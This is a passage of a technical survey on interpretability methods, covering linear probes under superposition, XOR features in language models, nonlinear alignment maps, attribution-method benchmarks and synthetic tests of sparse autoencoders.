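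The quadratic cost also comes from demanding that the probes work for every possible combination of k concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less, namely that they work with high probability on a given combination when the directions are random. The overlaps then have random signs and largely cancel, so that their sum grows as √k instead of k. Without noise, the probability of an error above ε is at most δ if

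d ≥ (2k / ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

For a million concepts with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, Vompa's bound gives about 15,300 dimensions, with all constants included. At 4,096 dimensions, it covers about 26 active concepts. The bound is conservative, and training may find better directions than random ones, so real models may well do better.

The gap between the two guarantees matters for validation because a test set contains only some combinations of concepts. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and this overlap helps the probe. It doesn't help with an unusual combination like Christmas in July. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that a linear probe can be perfect on the combinations it was trained on but fail on new ones, and they test this on synthetic activations.

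### The XOR puzzle

Interference makes linear probes do worse than the linear representation hypothesis might suggest, but they do surprisingly well at reading the XOR of two unrelated yes-or-no concepts from language models. If a model stores concepts a and b along two directions and adds them, the four combinations form a parallelogram. No linear probe can read a XOR b from this parallelogram, for the same reason that none can read XOR from raw bits. A probe that reads the XOR must be using something else in the activations.

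Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models store such XORs without any obvious need for them, but concluded that Shah was right. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop classified "starts with Alice XOR contains the word not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for that combination.

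Marks then shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but on the XOR they did no better than the 75 percent that predicting OR achieves. So the trained model's XOR was not simply a by-product of its size and architecture.

It doesn't take much to make an XOR readable. For values of 0 and 1,

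a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

so if a linear probe can read a, b and their AND, it can read their XOR. The AND only has to leave a small trace in the activations, as long as the trace lies outside the plane of the other two directions and is large compared with the noise. The post and the comments under it offer several accounts of how the trace gets there:

- The model may compute a slightly differently when b is present. Attention heads that carry information about both have to divide their attention between them, for example. Any systematic difference of this kind acts as an AND.
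- Many useful concepts may each correlate a little with a AND b, and a probe can add up these weak signals. Marks leaned towards this explanation while finding it a bit surprising that the signals would add up to near-perfect accuracy.
- Some XORs may be useful. Combining other concepts with "not" is an obvious way to handle negation. The early layers may also compute many combinations before it is clear which of them the later layers will need.

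Chance may also contribute. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. A commenter who tried small random networks found readable XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. This result is hard to reconcile with the shuffled LLaMA unless its features are less redundant than those in the commenter's test.

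The finding may also be less general than the original experiment suggests. Another commenter reported, with low confidence, a test of a different model on two concepts, "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each concept scored above 90 percent, but probes for their XOR reached only 75 percent. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, commenters found that XOR probes exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer at one point in training. The original dataset was also small, with 3,000 statements, fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of the activations.

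### What a stray XOR does to a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for *a* on data in which *b* is always false. On those data, *a* XOR *b* equals *a*, so the training labels fit both equally well. When *b* is true, *a* XOR *b* is the opposite of *a*.

The effect depends on how strongly each concept shows up in the activations. Write true as +1 and false as −1, so that a XOR b equals −ab. Let the activations contain a with strength s along one direction and the XOR with strength r along a perpendicular one. A simple probe, which takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes as its weights, gives a score of

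(s² + r²)·a when b is false

(s² − r²)·a when b is true

When b is true, the score is zero if s and r are equal, so the probe can only guess. If a is twice as strong as the XOR, the score keeps its sign but shrinks by 40 percent, which lowers accuracy only if there is noise.

Probes often generalise reasonably well to new data, which suggests that ordinary concepts are usually much stronger than their XORs. Marks found some evidence for this. The word "not" and the name "Alice" lined up with the first and third principal components of the activations (the directions of greatest variation), while their XOR only began to appear from the sixth component. A probe for whether a statement is true, trained on Alice's statements, also worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones.

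If b never varies in a validation set, a probe for a and a probe for a XOR b both score 100 percent, so the set can't distinguish them. Small, clean test tasks are especially likely to have this problem because they hold many things constant by design.

### Alignment maps without the linearity assumption

Allowing a more flexible readout, in case some concepts are stored nonlinearly, creates a problem that is clearest for alignment maps. Researchers use these maps to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

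An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns the d activations of a layer into d new numbers. The researcher assigns a block of these numbers to each variable of the algorithm. An interchange intervention with a base input x and a source input x′ then works as follows:

1. Run the network on both inputs and apply φ to the activations of each.
2. In the result for x, replace the variable's block with the one from x′.
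3. Apply the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives for x when the variable has the value it takes on x′.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of held-out interventions for which the two outputs match. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains φ by gradient descent to make the outputs match while keeping the network's weights fixed. In the original version of DAS, φ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), so each variable occupies a linear subspace.

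Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction the method can succeed for any algorithm that solves the task. They need five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
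4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some φ gives 100 percent accuracy on interventions that use values taken from real inputs. Roughly speaking, φ can work like a lookup table and do the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network. The activations identify the input, so φ can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in the assigned slot. After the swap, the inverse of φ can map the result to activations that make the network produce the required output.

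The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some on the IOI task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They used reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is Juana. Setting the variable to ABAB should change the answer to Kristi.

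On Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy even when the models were randomly initialised. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task, because a randomly initialised model can't. For the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose over training roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100 percent only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may do some of the computation themselves.

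A second experiment used a small network trained to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a short list of numbers. With linear maps, the variable for x₁ = x₂ was easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so accuracy no longer indicated where the variable was. On an untrained version of the network, the most complex maps scored above 80 percent.

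Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but allowing any map makes it possible to find almost any algorithm in almost any network. They know of no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier, after they realized that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself, and they never settled it.

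Testing the maps on new kinds of input partly solves this problem. When Sutter and colleagues used names that had not appeared in training, the maps could no longer align the random model with the algorithm. A nonlinear map still aligned the trained model perfectly, and a linear one aligned it reasonably well. So a flexible map can fit almost anything on inputs like those it was trained on, but the right new inputs can reveal this. Choosing them takes some knowledge of what the map might have memorised, since the random model still scored 100 percent on the ordinary test set, which contained no sentence from the training set.

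### Does the architecture favour linear readout?

Perhaps the dilemma rarely arises because transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have to store concepts linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue this in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, based on four properties of the architecture. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. Attention heads use a matrix to copy information from this total, and another matrix turns the final total into a score for each possible next token. The model uses the same parameters at every position in the text.

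They prove that any concept the model decodes through one of these matrices must lie in the same linear subspace in every context. The proof is that the decoded value is w · h for some fixed vector w, so only the component of h along w affects it, whatever the context.

Saurez and colleagues call a concept "communicable" only if it is linearly decodable, so the theorem's conclusion, that such concepts have a fixed linear form, is close to its premise. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the concepts a model uses are linearly decodable. About half of a transformer's layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a nonlinear function to weighted sums of the residual stream. A few such units were enough to recover z₁ from z₁ + 2z₂ in the earlier example. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can also do iterative nonlinear decoding, which would let them use concepts packed too densely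 for a linear probe to read.

An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports their argument but also shows its limits. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with an MLP. In some runs, the network reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In other runs, the network represented the numbers in a circle, as networks trained on modular arithmetic often do, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear output layer therefore seems to make a network more likely to represent its answer in a form that linear probes can read. But in an ordinary transformer, many intermediate results go to MLPs, and the experiment suggests that these results need not be linearly readable.

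Saurez and colleagues also compared the representation of a word such as "France" with those of phrases that imply it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the word was closer to the phrases for its own class than to those for other classes in 86 to 98 percent of attention heads, depending on the dataset. The classes were countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. The output layer has to be able to produce the words for these concepts, so the argument from architecture is strongest for them. It gives less reason to expect a linear representation of an intermediate result that corresponds to no word.

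Sutter and colleagues list known exceptions to the simplest view, that each concept has one direction. Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older architecture, store some sequences in a thoroughly nonlinear way. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged in a helix. Whether a circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is stated. Olah and Jermyn argue that it is about addition and scaling, and that a linear feature may have several dimensions.

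Linear probes can easily fail to detect circular structure in a model's activations. If a model stores the days of the week as seven points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one point from the other six, so seven linear probes, one for each day, would all succeed. Their scores would be the same if the model stored the days in seven unrelated directions, and they would not reveal the order of the days, which a model needs to work out what comes two days after Monday.

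## Attribution experiments that vary how nonlinear the task is

The formulas for attribution methods show that their scores can disagree once features interact, but they don't show how the methods compare on trained networks. Several groups have tested this by running the same methods on linear and nonlinear tasks where the correct explanation was known.

### Shapes in noise

The most direct early test is XAI-TRIS, which Clark and colleagues published in 2023. Its greyscale images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. A network has to sort the images into two classes. The four versions of the task all use a T-shaped and an L-shaped tetromino:

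- In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. A weighted sum of the pixels can tell them apart.
- The multiplicative task has the same layout, but the shape multiplies the background noise instead of adding to it. This changes how much the pixels vary but not their average, so a weighted sum performs at chance.
- In the task with moved shapes, the T or L can be anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
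- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes in fixed places. Each is either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

The background is white noise with independent pixels, a blurred version of that noise, or a photograph from ImageNet. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels correlated, which turns the pixels around a shape into suppressor variables.

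Clark and colleagues made 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They trained an MLP and a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image) on every task, and a logistic regression on the linear task. They applied sixteen attribution methods and compared the scores with the pixels the shapes occupy. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the locations of both the T and the L count as correct, since a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

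They used three metrics. Precision is the proportion of the k highest-scoring pixels that are correct, where k is the number of correct pixels. Importance mass accuracy is the proportion of the total importance that falls on correct pixels. The earth mover's distance is the average distance the importance would have to move to turn the method's map into the correct one. They divided this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect score is 1.

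The benchmark also has four null baselines that don't use the network: the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself. If a method can't beat them, its scores are not evidence that it has found anything about what the network learned.

### Mixed results

No method was best overall. Scores varied more on the nonlinear tasks than on the linear one, and most methods did better on the multiplicative task than on the moved-shapes task. Blurring the background lowered most scores. On blurred backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods on both the moved-shapes and XOR tasks. Networks with similar accuracy could have very different explanations, most clearly the MLP and the convolutional network on the moved-shapes task.

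PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that extend activation patterns to deep networks, had an odd record. They did well on the linear task and poorly on moved shapes, but they were the best of all the methods on XOR. (The XOR result is for the MLP only, because the convolutional networks that Clark and colleagues needed for these two methods did not train reliably.)

This is consistent with the theory. An activation pattern computed for the network's output gives both inputs of an XOR a score of zero, but PatternNet computes a pattern for every neuron, and a hidden neuron that fires when both shapes are bright covaries with their pixels. According to Clark and colleagues, the two methods pick up the complete signal, meaning the shapes for both classes. That is the correct answer in the XOR task, because every image contains both shapes in the same places.

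So the two methods succeeded on XOR because its shapes stay in fixed positions, as they do in the linear task. A researcher who used XOR as the hard test would conclude that the methods' success on the linear task carries over, while one who used moved shapes would conclude that it doesn't.

### How visible the shapes were

The comparison between tasks has a serious confound. Except in the multiplicative task, each image is a mixture

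α · (shape) + (1 − α) ·

after Clark and colleagues scale both parts to the same overall size. They chose α separately for each task and background, so that the networks would reach about 80 percent accuracy or more. On blurred backgrounds this gave an α of 0.02 for the linear task, 0.1 for XOR and 0.375 for moved shapes. The ratio of shape to background, α/(1 − α), was therefore about 5 times as high for XOR as for the linear task, and about 29 times as high for moved shapes.

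Edge detectors find bright shapes easily, so the Laplace filter may have won on moved shapes more because the shapes were bright than because the task was nonlinear. Clark and colleagues advise taking those results "with a pinch of salt". They suggest fixing the signal strength across tasks instead, though some networks would then fail to learn the harder tasks. Accuracy also differed between tasks. With white noise, the networks made almost no errors on XOR but got about one image in ten wrong on the linear task.

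*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reduces this problem by varying α from 0.1 to 0.9 within the linear, XOR and moved-shape tasks. The paper introduces PatternLocal, which uses nearby training images to convert the slopes from a local fit such as LIME's into activation patterns. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR and moved shapes, except that edge detectors matched or beat it on moved shapes with blurred backgrounds. Tuning helped PatternLocal, though. The researchers tuned each method's settings against the correct answers on a separate set of images, which nobody can do for a real model, and PatternLocal had four settings to tune while plain gradients had none.

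The same paper also reports a test on 7,500 brain scans. The artificial lesions in each scan are either all compact or all irregular, and a convolutional network has to tell which. The task resembles the one with moved shapes, but with real anatomy as the background. PatternLocal came second to last of nine methods, with an earth mover's distance of 0.166 (lower is better). Integrated gradients came first with 0.101, and both edge detectors did worse than all the gradient-based methods. When the researchers counted only the image patches with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest distance. The best method therefore depended on the background and the scoring rule as well as on the kind of nonlinearity.

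The effect of correlation between pixels also needs to be separated from the effect of nonlinearity. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) reran an 8 × 8 version of XAI-TRIS after decorrelating the blurred images with linear transformations. With the three best transformations, average scores returned almost to their level with white-noise backgrounds, though some methods and architectures benefited much more than others. Much of the damage from blurred backgrounds therefore seems to come from the correlations. The evidence is indirect because the team had to train new networks on the transformed images.

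### Rankings on Boolean formulae

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained networks to compute formulae from twelve bits without error. One formula was (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄), which depends on only four of the bits. Visibility isn't an issue here because every input is a single bit.

They first repeated a 2020 test by Tritscher and colleagues, in which an input is relevant if it decides the value of the operation it feeds into. For example, only the false input is relevant in "true AND false", because changing it would make the result true. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a method's top-scoring inputs were exactly the relevant ones.

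| Method | AND | OR | XOR | XOR AND XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99.2 | 98.6 | 100 | 63.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 95.8 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Shapley values | 88.0 | 87.8 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| Saliency | 84.2 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 77.4 |
| Input × gradient | 13.6 | 64.2 | 19.8 | 31.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

B-ReX, the study's own method, masks groups of inputs and then splits up the groups that matter. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. KernelSHAP and the row labelled "Shapley values" both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them presumably comes from estimation error at the software's default settings. Scores on a benchmark like this depend on how each method is implemented as well as on the method itself.

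The methods rank in the same order on AND and XOR, so Spearman's ρ is 1. Between AND and the conjunction of XORs, ρ is 0.6, which a random ordering of six methods would reach about one time in eight. Much of that correlation comes from input × gradient and KernelSHAP, which rank fifth and sixth on all four formulae. Among the other four methods, ρ is −0.4, because saliency rises from fourth place to first and B-ReX drops from first to third. Testing on an easy formula was enough here to identify the two worst methods, but it didn't help in choosing among the other four.

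The perfect agreement between AND and XOR is also less impressive than it looks. Changing either input of an XOR always changes the result, so the same inputs are relevant in every case, and a method only has to find which inputs the network uses. In the conjunction of two XORs, the relevant inputs depend on the input values. If one XOR is true and the other false, only the false one's inputs are relevant.

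Performance fell further on longer formulae. On formulae with ten variables and only AND and OR, Shapley values picked exactly the relevant inputs 49 percent of the time, DeepLIFT 47 percent and saliency 38 percent. With XORs in the formula, these figures fell to 15, 12 and 24 percent.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues consider the test's definition of relevance too narrow. In "true OR true", neither input decides the result alone, but they argue that both matter. They prefer a measure called the degree of responsibility:

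responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one flips the result. Each input of "true OR true" has k = 1 and so a responsibility of 1/2. On randomly generated formulae, B-ReX came closest to the correct responsibilities at every size, but it was built to estimate responsibility, so the measure favours it. Saliency was closer to the correct values on formulae that could include NOT and XOR than on those with only AND and OR, at every size from three to ten variables. Nonlinearity evidently doesn't hurt every method on every measure.

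### From the best method to the worst

A single method can account for most of the change in ranking. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on three datasets with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after some noise. In the linear dataset the scores are weighted sums of five features. The other two datasets use these scores:

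| Dataset | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | sin(x₀) + x₁² | x₂x₃ + x₄ | cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² |
| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂ | x₃x₄ + x₅ | x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ |

Katakam's proposed method, AGOP-IxG, is input × gradient with a filter that keeps the directions in which gradients tend to be large across the training data. In the results below, the first number is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the correct scores, averaged over test examples. The percentage is the overlap between the method's top features and the correct ones.

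| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 89.5% | 0.52, 51.4% | 0.53, 52.1% |
| LIME | 0.70, 91.5% | 0.36, 42.3% | 0.23, 36.7% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 80.1% | 0.51, 51.5% | 0.47, 47.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 68.5% | 0.40, 44.1% | 0.43, 46.3% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52, 64.3% | 0.40, 44.0% | 0.43, 46.7% |

LIME ranks second of the five methods by rank correlation on the linear dataset but last on both nonlinear datasets, while the other four keep their order. The ρ between the methods' order on the linear dataset and their order on either nonlinear one is 0.4. When the methods are ranked by top features instead, LIME falls from first to last and ρ is −0.1. Someone who chose a method by its top features on the linear dataset would have picked the worst one for interactions.

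The reason is probably that LIME fits a linear model locally, which suits data that are linear everywhere. SHAP and the gradient methods don't rely on such a fit, and their order stayed almost the same.

Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card default, by removing the features with the highest average scores and retraining the network. AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third on the other. But the differences were tiny, and this test measures how well a method ranks features overall, not how well it explains single predictions.

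### Models that use several cues

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022), which predates XAI-TRIS, varied how many objects a network relies on. The images in its benchmark, SMERF, can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, at random positions on a black background. Under the two simple rules, the label depends on one object. Under one of the five complex rules, it depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if it isn't. Like XOR, that rule is not linearly separable, since adding the small box can change the label in either direction. Another complex rule gives a positive label only when both boxes are present, which is AND and therefore linearly separable. So the benchmark's scale of complexity reflects the number of relevant objects rather than how nonlinear the rule is.

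Kim and colleagues counted a method as successful if more than half of the importance it assigned fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most of the ten methods passed on average. All ten did worse under the complex rules. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs) only just passed. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation were weak under both sets of rules. The methods ranked in roughly the same order under both.

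The averages also hide many failures. Under the complex rules, the only method that passed for every combination of objects was a variant of LRP, and it did so only for the AND of the two boxes. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the scores even when the rule stayed simple, so part of the drop may come from crowded images. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case scores fell far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

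### What the data contain and what the network uses

Clark and colleagues define the correct answer in XAI-TRIS by how they made the images, so every pixel of a shape counts. They acknowledge that a network may need only some of those pixels. Suppose a network solves the linear task with 32 of the 512 pixels that the T and L cover (ignoring their blurred edges), and a method gives importance to those 32 and no others. If ties among the remaining pixels are broken at random, the method's precision is about 17 percent, even though it has correctly identified the pixels the network uses. Its importance mass accuracy is 100 percent, which is why the benchmark includes that metric.

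When a network relies on pixels outside the shapes, a method that correctly identifies those pixels scores lower on all of the metrics. The lower score is appropriate if the explanation is meant to be true to the data, but not if it is meant to be true to the model.

If the network trained on Katakam's linear dataset had learned a linear function, SHAP, integrated gradients and input × gradient would give nearly identical scores. Their correlations with the correct answer range from 0.52 to 0.64, so the network must compute a nonlinear function. Input × gradient put 30 percent of its importance on the 15 noise features, while AGOP-IxG put 7 percent there. If the network overfitted and responds to noise, the 30 percent could describe it more accurately, and the filter in AGOP-IxG may do well partly because it averages away the network's quirks.

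The nonlinear datasets have the same problem. Katakam calculates the correct scores for them by applying input × gradient to the function that generated the labels. Plain input × gradient would therefore be perfect on that function, but on the trained network it correlates with the correct scores at only about 0.4. Most of that error must come from differences between the network and the function. Even a perfect classifier can differ from the function, because adding the same amount to all three class scores leaves every label unchanged. Katakam leaves out misclassified examples for a related reason, but the network may still reach a correct label in an unexpected way.

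Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, pair synthetic datasets with networks whose weights they set by hand. Some of the networks compute weighted sums, and in others one feature cancels another or changes its weight. They argue that attribution scores derived from the data are guaranteed to be correct only for the best possible model, not for an imperfectly trained one. Setting the weights by hand avoids this problem, but the resulting network may be unlike anything that training produces. Their tests also revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

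Kim and colleagues used a trained network only once it had almost perfect accuracy on new images for every combination of objects that its rule covers. The Boolean networks pass a stricter check, since twelve bits have only 4,096 combinations and every one can be tested. But a formula defines outputs only for true and false inputs, whereas a gradient also depends on how the network behaves between those values. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues point out that the slope a network learns for XOR may not faithfully reflect the formula.

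In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) tested a method that compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context, applying it to both the true functions and fitted models. On the true functions, the method found no false interactions, and its values had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones. On the fitted models, its precision in finding the interacting pairs was 0.86 to 0.91. Some of that loss must come from the models having learned slightly different functions, but not all of it, because established interaction scores reached 0.91 to 0.95 on the same models.

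Benchmarks for language models also need a source for the correct answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, using real text with annotated correct answers, and *GECOBench* (2024) uses gender-controlled text to measure biases in explanations. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", so "keys" is the correct answer. If a model chose "are" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would look wrong.

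In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied what a network relies on while using real photographs. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. In the first, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC was 92 percent on similar photographs but 79 percent when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

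Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the relative importance that the five attribution methods gave to the watermark area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3 percent. The attribution maps also looked much like the output of a Laplace filter. The watermark area may deserve some importance even when the watermark was not a clue, because networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test images had one. The measure of relative importance also ignores whether a pixel counts for or against a class, so it would not detect a change from one to the other.

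In a well-known 2019 demonstration, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers took this as evidence that the method had revealed the model's reliance on the watermark. Clark and colleagues reproduced the result with the same settings, but LRP also highlighted the watermark in networks for which it had never been a clue.

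## Experiments on synthetic activations with known features

A recurring problem in tests of attribution methods is that a trained network may not use the features researchers put into its data. Tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can avoid this problem by leaving out the network. An SAE learns from activation vectors, so researchers can create these vectors by adding up directions they have chosen, then check whether the SAE finds those directions.

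### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of numbers u, called latents, most of which are zero:

u = σ(E(h − b) + c)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

ĥ = Du + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ sets small values to zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. The training loss is

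‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(u)

where S is a penalty on active latents, such as the sum of their absolute values. Many SAEs also have a term that revives latents that never activate. The main architectures differ in how they keep most latents at zero:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and leave the rest to the penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs set every value below a learned threshold to zero.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest ones across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs.
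- Matryoshka SAEs have to rebuild the activation from the first few latents alone, then from larger and larger sets. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have no encoder matrix. They find the dictionary direction that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on the remainder.

The SAE training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It doesn't measure whether those latents match the true features, so researchers have to hope that an SAE that reconstructs well has found them.

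### Adding up known directions

Synthetic activations follow the formula of the linear representation hypothesis, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. A researcher picks the directions a₁, …, aₘ, usually at random. For each sample, a program selects which features are active, draws a strength for each of them, and adds up the directions scaled by their strengths. The SAE receives only these sums, without the directions or strengths used to make them.

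Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Real concepts are rarely independent, so the benchmark adds two kinds of structure:

- Correlation: the program draws a Gaussian number for every feature, and a feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature is. Some of the numbers are correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
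- Hierarchy: 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each. They deliberately made the SAEs too small to give every feature its own latent, because a language model probably has more concepts than any SAE has latents.

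Since the true features are known, the benchmark can measure recovery separately from reconstruction. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

The first measure of recovery, matched similarity, is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and true features, after pairing each latent with a different feature to make that average as high as possible. It equals 1 if every latent has exactly the right direction. The second measure, F1, combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

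### Five patterns from language models

The synthetic test reproduced five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models:

1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched similarity and F1, although they reconstructed activations poorly.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction, but poor matched similarity and F1.
3. SAEs did worse than supervised probes. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labelled examples of the same activations reached 0.97.
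4. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.
5. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed almost equally well.

Several of these patterns concern how architectures rank, which a predictive test has to get right. Matryoshka SAEs also stayed ahead on recovery, and Matching Pursuit SAEs on reconstruction, when the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and how often features were active changed. This is the best evidence from work on synthetic activations that an easy test can predict results on a harder one.

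When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better but recovered the features less well, apparently because their flexible encoder exploits chance overlaps between directions. Researchers couldn't run this experiment on a language model, because they don't know its true features or how much those features overlap.

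This evidence is limited because the patterns were public before the benchmark existed, and reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a real prediction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents learned mixtures of correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right directions and the same limit. When there are too few active latents to represent every active feature, a mixture captures part of what the SAE would otherwise leave out. The mixing can also be negative. For example, a latent for French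 poetry might subtract a small amount of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely appear together.

They then looked for a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the true features. On the toy data, the average similarity between pairs of dictionary directions was lowest when the SAE had the correct number of active latents. This measure was also useful on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the number chosen this way coincided with the best performance on probing tasks.

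Both tests assume that features are linear. In SynthSAEBench, every feature has one fixed direction, and linear probes detect the 4,096 most common features with an average AUROC of 99.99 percent. The hierarchy makes a child feature's strength depend on its parent's, but the activation is still a weighted sum of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, meaning that an architecture that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true is unlikely to work on a real model. That inference is reasonable, but a good score would be no evidence that an SAE can handle features such as days of the week arranged in a circle, because the benchmark contains no such features.

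### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler test with more features per dimension. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, matching the true values.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43 percent.

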